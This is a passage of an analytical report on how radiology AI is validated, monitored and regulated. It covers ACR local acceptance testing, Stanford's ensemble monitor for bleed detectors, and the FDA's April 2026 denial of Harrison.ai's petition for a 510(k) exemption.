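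As with labelling instructions, the FDA's reviewers may have seen studies that the public summaries leave out. That could explain why the public documents for the remaining quarter or so of the 903 devices don't say whether a study took place. It doesn't explain the quarter that explicitly reported no clinical performance study. Their makers may have done other tests, though, and those may be enough for a simple measuring tool.

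The surveys are therefore better evidence of how transparent FDA review is than of how rigorous it is, and the two problems need different remedies. Regulators have to demand the studies if companies are not doing them, but publishing the studies would be enough if they already exist and are confidential.

### Langlotz on training data and trustworthiness

Langlotz considered transparency from the buyer's perspective. By July 2024, he told Stanford HAI, radiologists could choose from more than 600 FDA-cleared algorithms and more than 100 companies selling AI products. Participants in a workshop he had led that May discussed two formats for the fuller disclosure of training data he wanted. A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits, while a data sheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. The participants compared these to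 "Table 1", the table describing patients in a clinical trial report.

A table like this for the bleeding detector might give the patients' ages and sex, the number of hospitals, the makes of scanner and the share of scans with bleeding. A children's hospital could quickly rule the product out if every patient was over 18. A general hospital could see that 10% of the test scans showed bleeding, compared with 2% of its own, and would expect a larger share of its alarms to be false than in the test. But the table would not show that sensitivity would fall to 85%, which the hospital could learn only by testing the detector.

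Langlotz thought the FDA was making good progress on this, partly through work with an international consortium. But the agency's January 2025 draft guidance describes transparency and explainability as "important factors" without requiring them, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026). Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored medical AI products on how much their makers had made public. Products with peer-reviewed papers scored 22.7% to 60.9%, and those without scored 6.4% to 11.8%. The paper calls for laws that specify what companies must publish.

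Larson expected transparency and standards to create trust in AI products. Langlotz draws a finer distinction in *Curtis P. Langlotz’s responses to interview questions from Tal Behar*. Because AI can be "persuasive but wrong", he separates trust, which people sometimes misplace, from trustworthiness, which a system has to earn. He names four ways to earn it:

- randomised trials that show better outcomes for patients
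- rigorous governance to make sure a system performs well in a new setting
- accurate explanations of the system's conclusions
- well-calibrated measures of confidence

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the worked example, 51% of the alarms in the test set were correct, so a program that gave each alarm a confidence of 51% would be well calibrated there. At the hospital, only 15% of the alarms are correct, so the same figure would be far too high and would mislead a radiologist who trusted it. Good calibration in Phase II therefore doesn't guarantee it in Phase III. Randomised trials of patient outcomes, the first item on Langlotz's list, go further than the four phases in the 2021 brief.

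### Local validation in the ACR-SIIM practice parameter

The American College of Radiology has made local validation professional guidance through a practice parameter. Its Council approved the parameter at the College's 2026 annual meeting, The ICE Community reported. Larson chairs the College's Commission on Quality and Safety, one of the two commissions that developed the parameter.

Under the version that went to the Council for a vote, each practice should set up a governance group that includes at least one imaging physician. Members should have no stake in the product under review, and a radiologist who requests a product should not help decide on it. The group keeps an inventory of the practice's AI tools, with their versions and intended uses.

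Before full deployment, the practice runs what the American College of Radiology calls local acceptance testing. Physicians qualified to read the scans without AI try the software on local data, either on a system separate from patient care or with a few users. The scans should come from different scanners and protocols and include good and poor images. The practice agrees on acceptable performance in advance, with attention to relevant patient groups, so that it cannot relax the standard after seeing the results. It then records the test protocol and results, trains its users and continues to monitor the software.

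The College also encourages manufacturers to supply summaries of their training and evaluation data, performance figures for subgroups, and confidence scores where regulation allows. The parameter is guidance and states that it is not a legal standard of care. It sets no minimum number of scans and no pass mark.

Even this may be too much for small practices. If 2% of head scans show bleeding, a practice needs about 5,000 scans to find 100 bleeds. At 20 head scans a week, that takes nearly five years. The practice can save time by searching old reports for bleeds and adding a sample of scans without them, because sensitivity and specificity can be measured separately. With 100 bleeds, a measured sensitivity of 85% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 95%. But old scans are a poor test if the practice has since replaced its scanner,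 and somebody still has to check the cases and run the software.

The College says that one person can fill several roles and that a larger health system, a regional collaboration or the vendor can share the work. Regional cooperation seems the most promising option, since practices with similar scanners and patients could pool their cases. Help from the vendor is convenient but brings back the conflict of interest that the recommendations in the 2021 paper were meant to remove. A third party's test set can screen out weak products, but it cannot show how a product performs on a practice's own scanners.

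Paying for local validation is another possible answer. Participants in a 2022 workshop of the College and the Radiological Society of North America wanted local teams to validate AI and to be rewarded with credentialing and reimbursement, according to *Proceedings From the 2022 ACR-RSNA Workshop on Safety, Effectiveness, Reliability, and Transparency*. The College already offers a credential, the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI designation, but it doesn't cover a data scientist's salary.

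The guidance also divides responsibility differently from Larson's 2020 proposal, in which the manufacturer would make sure its algorithm performed properly at every site. Under the practice parameter, the practice does the testing, and the practice and its physicians are ultimately responsible and liable for the care they give with the software. A small practice that cannot afford a proper test would still be liable.

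## Monitoring after clearance, and whether it can replace premarket review

In the durability phase, the last of the four that Larson and colleagues proposed, hospitals and the manufacturer keep checking an algorithm in routine use. Performance can decline even if the software doesn't change, because a hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating different patients. The Radiological Society of North America (2026) told the FDA that practices have learned to watch for this "diagnostic drift".

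Monitoring is hard because nobody knows the correct diagnosis when the algorithm gives its answer. A suspicious spot on a mammogram may need a biopsy, and a patient may go home with a bleed that everyone overlooked. Hospitals therefore check algorithms in retrospect, usually by having radiologists label a small sample of old scans. Comparing the algorithm's output with the radiologists' reports is cheaper, but the reports can be wrong too. Suppose an algorithm finds 17 of 20 bleeds, and the radiologists overlook two of the three it missed. The reports then include only 18 bleeds, so the algorithm appears to have found 94% of bleeds when it found 85%.

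### The ensembled monitoring model

Larson's laboratory at Stanford has tried to get around the missing answer by measuring agreement between models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe an "ensembled monitoring model" for software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. Larson is one of the two senior authors. The monitor works like this:

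1. The hospital sends each scan to the commercial detector and, in parallel, to five other neural networks that the researchers trained for the same task.
2. Each of the five gives its own answer, bleeding or no bleeding.
3. The monitor counts how many of them agree with the detector.
4. It converts the count into increased, similar or decreased confidence. If the detector reports bleeding, confidence falls when two or fewer networks agree. If the detector reports no bleeding, confidence falls only when all five disagree.
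5. When confidence is low, the radiologist can set the detector's answer aside and read the scan in the usual way.

The monitor needs only the scan and the detector's final answer, so it works on commercial products whose makers keep the inner workings secret.

The researchers trained the five networks on 18,370 scans from a public competition dataset. They then tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed bleeding, using one FDA-cleared detector and one open-source model. The results for the cleared product were:

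| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The cleared detector was wrong on 592 scans, or one in five. Judging from the paper's breakdown of these cases, it missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, about 40%, and raised only 60 false alarms. Bleeds were much more common in this test set than among Stanford's ordinary patients, and they may also have been harder to see than those in the company's own tests. Even so, the result shows that clearance guarantees little about how well a detector will work at a particular hospital.

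At least one network disagreed on 454 of the 592 errors. All six models were wrong on the other 138, of which 117 were missed bleeds. Most of these scans showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it. Fang and colleagues are particularly concerned about such cases because unanimous agreement could give a doctor false confidence.

The researchers also recalculated the results for groups of patients in which bleeding is more or less common. In the table, "gain" is the relative rise in the detector's accuracy if radiologists correct every error the monitor flags. A "needless review" is a flag on a correct answer.

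| Share of scans with bleeding | Detector reports bleeding: gain | Needless reviews | Detector reports none: gain | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The 38% improvement looks large because the starting point is low. When only 5% of scans show bleeding, the paper's counts imply that about 46% of the detector's alarms are correct, and the monitor would raise that to roughly 63%. The monitor helps much less when the detector reports no bleeding, and the missed bleeds are among those scans.

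No radiologists took part in this comparison. The gains depend on radiologists always getting flagged cases right, so the study does not show that the monitor saves time or prevents misdiagnosis in practice. It also didn't test drift. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could track agreement from week to week and investigate a sudden change. That seems sensible, but a fall in agreement would not show which model had got worse, and a new scanner could cause all six to make the same errors.

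### Who should do the monitoring

A hospital would need a separate set of networks, and labelled scans to train them, for each task it wanted to monitor. Few hospitals could keep up with the number of devices being cleared. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone. Radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI devices the agency had authorized by December 2025, according to Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*.

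A May 2026 policy brief that Larson co-wrote argues that monitoring "cannot rest solely with individual institutions". It recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. It adds that an independent body may need to oversee the monitoring, because vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work. For radiology, the brief proposes the American College of Radiology, which could make monitoring part of the accreditation process it is developing for AI. The brief also reports that the ensemble used for monitoring performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups, so the ensemble needs checking too.

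The American College of Radiology already runs a registry called Assess-AI, which collects real-world data on how AI products perform at participating practices and compares each site with national benchmarks. In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the College (2026) said that such a registry should also break down performance by patient group and technical factors. An article in the College's *Bulletin* describes the registry as monitoring by an independent third party, but acknowledges that much of the work falls on the radiologists who use the products.

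A registry's main advantage is speed. If a finding appears on one in 1,000 chest X-rays, a practice that reads 20,000 a year sees only 20 cases, so it could take a year to notice that its software misses six of them instead of the expected two. Fifty such practices together would see 20 cases in about a week. But pooling cases doesn't establish the correct diagnosis for each one. If the practices all treat the radiologist's report as correct, the registry measures the software's agreement with radiologists.

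The FDA's database of device problems, MAUDE, relies on complaints. The College calls it inadequate for radiology AI because a radiologist who disagrees with the software rarely files one and instead writes the correct finding in the report. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring real-world performance, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the request set no new expectations.

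### Predetermined change control plans

Finding a decline in performance is of limited use if the manufacturer can't fix it quickly. Suppose a bleeding detector does badly on a new make of scanner. If the company's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers retraining for new scanners and sets the sensitivity the new version must reach, the company can retrain the detector and, if it meets that requirement, release it without another submission to the FDA. A change outside the plan still needs review.

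The Radiological Society of North America says that manufacturers use these plans inconsistently and wants the FDA to make them mandatory. It also wants hospitals, as well as vendors, to report problems directly to the agency, because a vendor cannot see how its product interacts with the other products a practice uses. The society also wants vendors to keep version histories and give practices long-term access to old versions, so that a radiologist could rerun a scan on the earlier software to check whether an update had changed the result.

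### The Harrison.ai petition

After leading a workshop in May 2024, Langlotz told Stanford HAI there was "a sense" that postmarket surveillance should get more emphasis, "rather than pre-market clearance", and he called the dynamic healthy. He was describing the mood of the meeting, and in the same interview he said developers were fortunate to have a neutral party ensuring that health AI is safe and effective.

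In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells imaging AI, petitioned the FDA to adopt a concrete version of the idea for computer-aided detection, diagnosis and triage software, known together as CAD. Under the proposal, a manufacturer with one earlier 510(k) clearance could sell further CAD products without a new 510(k). For triage software, the earlier clearance would have to be for triage. For the other types, a clearance for any of them would suffice, so a company with a cleared fracture detector could then sell software that assesses possible cancers.

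In exchange, the manufacturer would carry out a postmarket plan that included performance monitoring, make the AI's results exportable, put the instructions inside the software, and sell only to sites that trained their users. The existing rules on quality systems and device performance would still apply.

The law allows such an exemption if the FDA finds that a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. One factor the agency considers is whether users can readily detect changes in a device before they cause harm, according to the Federal Register notice (2025). By law, the petition would have counted as granted if the FDA had not answered within 180 days, or by around April 20, 2026.

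### The case for the exemption

Harrison.ai argues that American patients go without software that patients elsewhere already have. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026), the company says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and that the country may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. In rural hospitals, a chest X-ray taken at night may wait a long time to be read. Software that checks for more than 100 findings could pick up a lung cancer that would otherwise go unnoticed until it was harder to treat.

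The company also objects to the evidence the FDA requires, especially studies in which many radiologists read many scans with and without the software. It considers these studies expensive and often unlike real practice, and favours well-designed tests of the software alone. It adds that the FDA doesn't systematically track how often companies remove findings from a product to get it through review, so nobody knows how much American doctors are missing.

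Dreyer, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and Hillis, a neurologist there, criticized the FDA's eventual refusal in RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk*. They disclose ties to Harrison.ai through board service and joint research. They write that the company's chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but only five in the United States. They also cite a review that found that 97% of ophthalmology AI devices were on sale in the European Union and 8% in the United States.

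Dreyer and Hillis blame the FDA's bias towards refusing on a system built for products with fixed and limited outputs, in which premarket review feels like the only real chance to stop a bad device. Doctors are subject to licensing, credentialing and re-evaluation throughout their careers, and Dreyer and Hillis think diagnostic AI should be too. They want to combine premarket review with monitoring. They concede that the petition probably needed refinement, but they object to the FDA treating its faults as a reason to defend the current system.

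The figures are strong evidence that access differs, but weaker evidence that patients are worse off, because more products on sale abroad could also reflect lower regulatory standards there, and very few AI devices anywhere have been studied for their effect on patient outcomes. Langlotz has doubts about how much this kind of software helps. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), he said that detection and triage algorithms can in some ways slow radiology down, because radiologists have to check every detection and decide which are false. He wasn't commenting on the petition, but a product with 124 findings could add a lot of such work.

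### The radiologists' replies

The American College of Radiology neither endorsed nor opposed the petition. It listed ten changes it would want if the FDA granted a modified version, including these:

- The manufacturer's earlier clearance should be for the same type of device, with comparable technology and in a related clinical area. Clearance for a chest X-ray product should not open the way for one that reads chest CT.
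- A public summary of each product should replace the 510(k) summary, which would no longer exist.
- Manufacturers should take part in an independent national registry, and sell only to sites that commit to doing the same.
- The FDA should audit companies' monitoring, and open a new channel through which hospitals and registries can report problems.
- The FDA should review the exemption periodically and be ready to withdraw it.

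The registry condition would have made the petition much safer, though the College had an interest in it, since it named its own registry, Assess-AI, as a suitable example. The College came close to Harrison.ai's view on one point, saying the FDA could consider relying on tests of the software alone if only people qualified to read the scans themselves may use the product.

The College's members said patient safety should be the FDA's highest priority. They also worried about who would validate and monitor AI, since practices receive no dedicated payment for either task and small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

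The Radiological Society of North America opposed the petition outright in a letter signed by its board chair, Carolyn Meltzer. Langlotz is a past president of the society, but his name is not on the letter. The society argues that imaging AI can fail without anyone noticing, because a missed finding looks just like a normal result, whereas a broken machine usually attracts attention. It also argues that one good product doesn't guarantee that the next will be good, because mammograms and brain scans differ in their physics, artefacts and patients. Since monitoring of AI devices is still underdeveloped, it says, removing premarket review would leave "essentially no systematic checkpoint".

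### The FDA's refusal

The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. Carey reports that most of the more than 45 comments had opposed it. In its answer, the agency rejected the premise that clearance of one product is evidence of a company's competence with the next. A 510(k) shows that one device is equivalent to another, and the company might not use the same processes for its next product. The right dataset and reference standard also differ from one task to another. For example, testing whether software finds a lesion requires different methods from testing whether it correctly scores a lesion that a doctor has marked.

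The agency also disputed that radiologists would notice when the software made a mistake. With a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy, and the answer may come only after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. Finally, the petition would have let each company judge its own product's risk and decide what monitoring was proportionate, without giving the FDA a way to evaluate those plans. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the letter cited the limitations of postmarket monitoring.

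According to the letter, over several years the FDA put every 510(k) submission under a particular CAD product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a CAD authorization. The FDA sees this as evidence that experienced companies still make mistakes that review catches, while Harrison.ai sees it as evidence that the requirements are unreasonable. The figure doesn't show how many of the products had flaws that would have harmed patients, so it can't settle the dispute. It does count against the petition's central condition, because companies with an earlier clearance still failed to meet the FDA's standard.

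The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to achieve some of the petition's aims. Harrison.ai replied that these plans don't reduce the evidence needed to bring a product that detects many findings to market, and that requirement is its main complaint. The company has kept working with the agency. In late November 2026 it announced that the FDA had granted breakthrough device designation to its software for drafting radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation can speed up review but doesn't authorize the company to sell the software.

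### Where the 2021 recommendations point

Larson, Langlotz and their co-authors wanted an algorithm's capability tested under controlled conditions before it reached the clinic, and its durability monitored afterwards. The petition kept the monitoring but dropped the outside check on capability. The 2021 recommendations therefore support the FDA's position on whether monitoring can replace premarket review. This is an inference from a text written five years before the petition, and it doesn't show what Langlotz thinks of the petition itself.

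The study from Larson's laboratory suggests the same conclusion. All five networks agreed with the cleared detector on nearly a quarter of its errors. Monitoring also reveals a weakness only after the software has read real patients' scans, while a premarket test can reveal it on stored scans.

However, the recommendations don't endorse the current system, in which a 510(k) does not require a shared task definition or an independent test on hidden scans, and routine monitoring remains largely voluntary. A version of the exemption closer to the 2021 proposal would have let an experienced company skip the 510(k) if a third-party evaluator had tested the software on each new finding before sale and a registry tracked it afterwards. That might have reduced the costs Harrison.ai complained about, since companies could share the evaluator's scans. The College's ten conditions came close to this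 on monitoring, but none required an independent test before sale.
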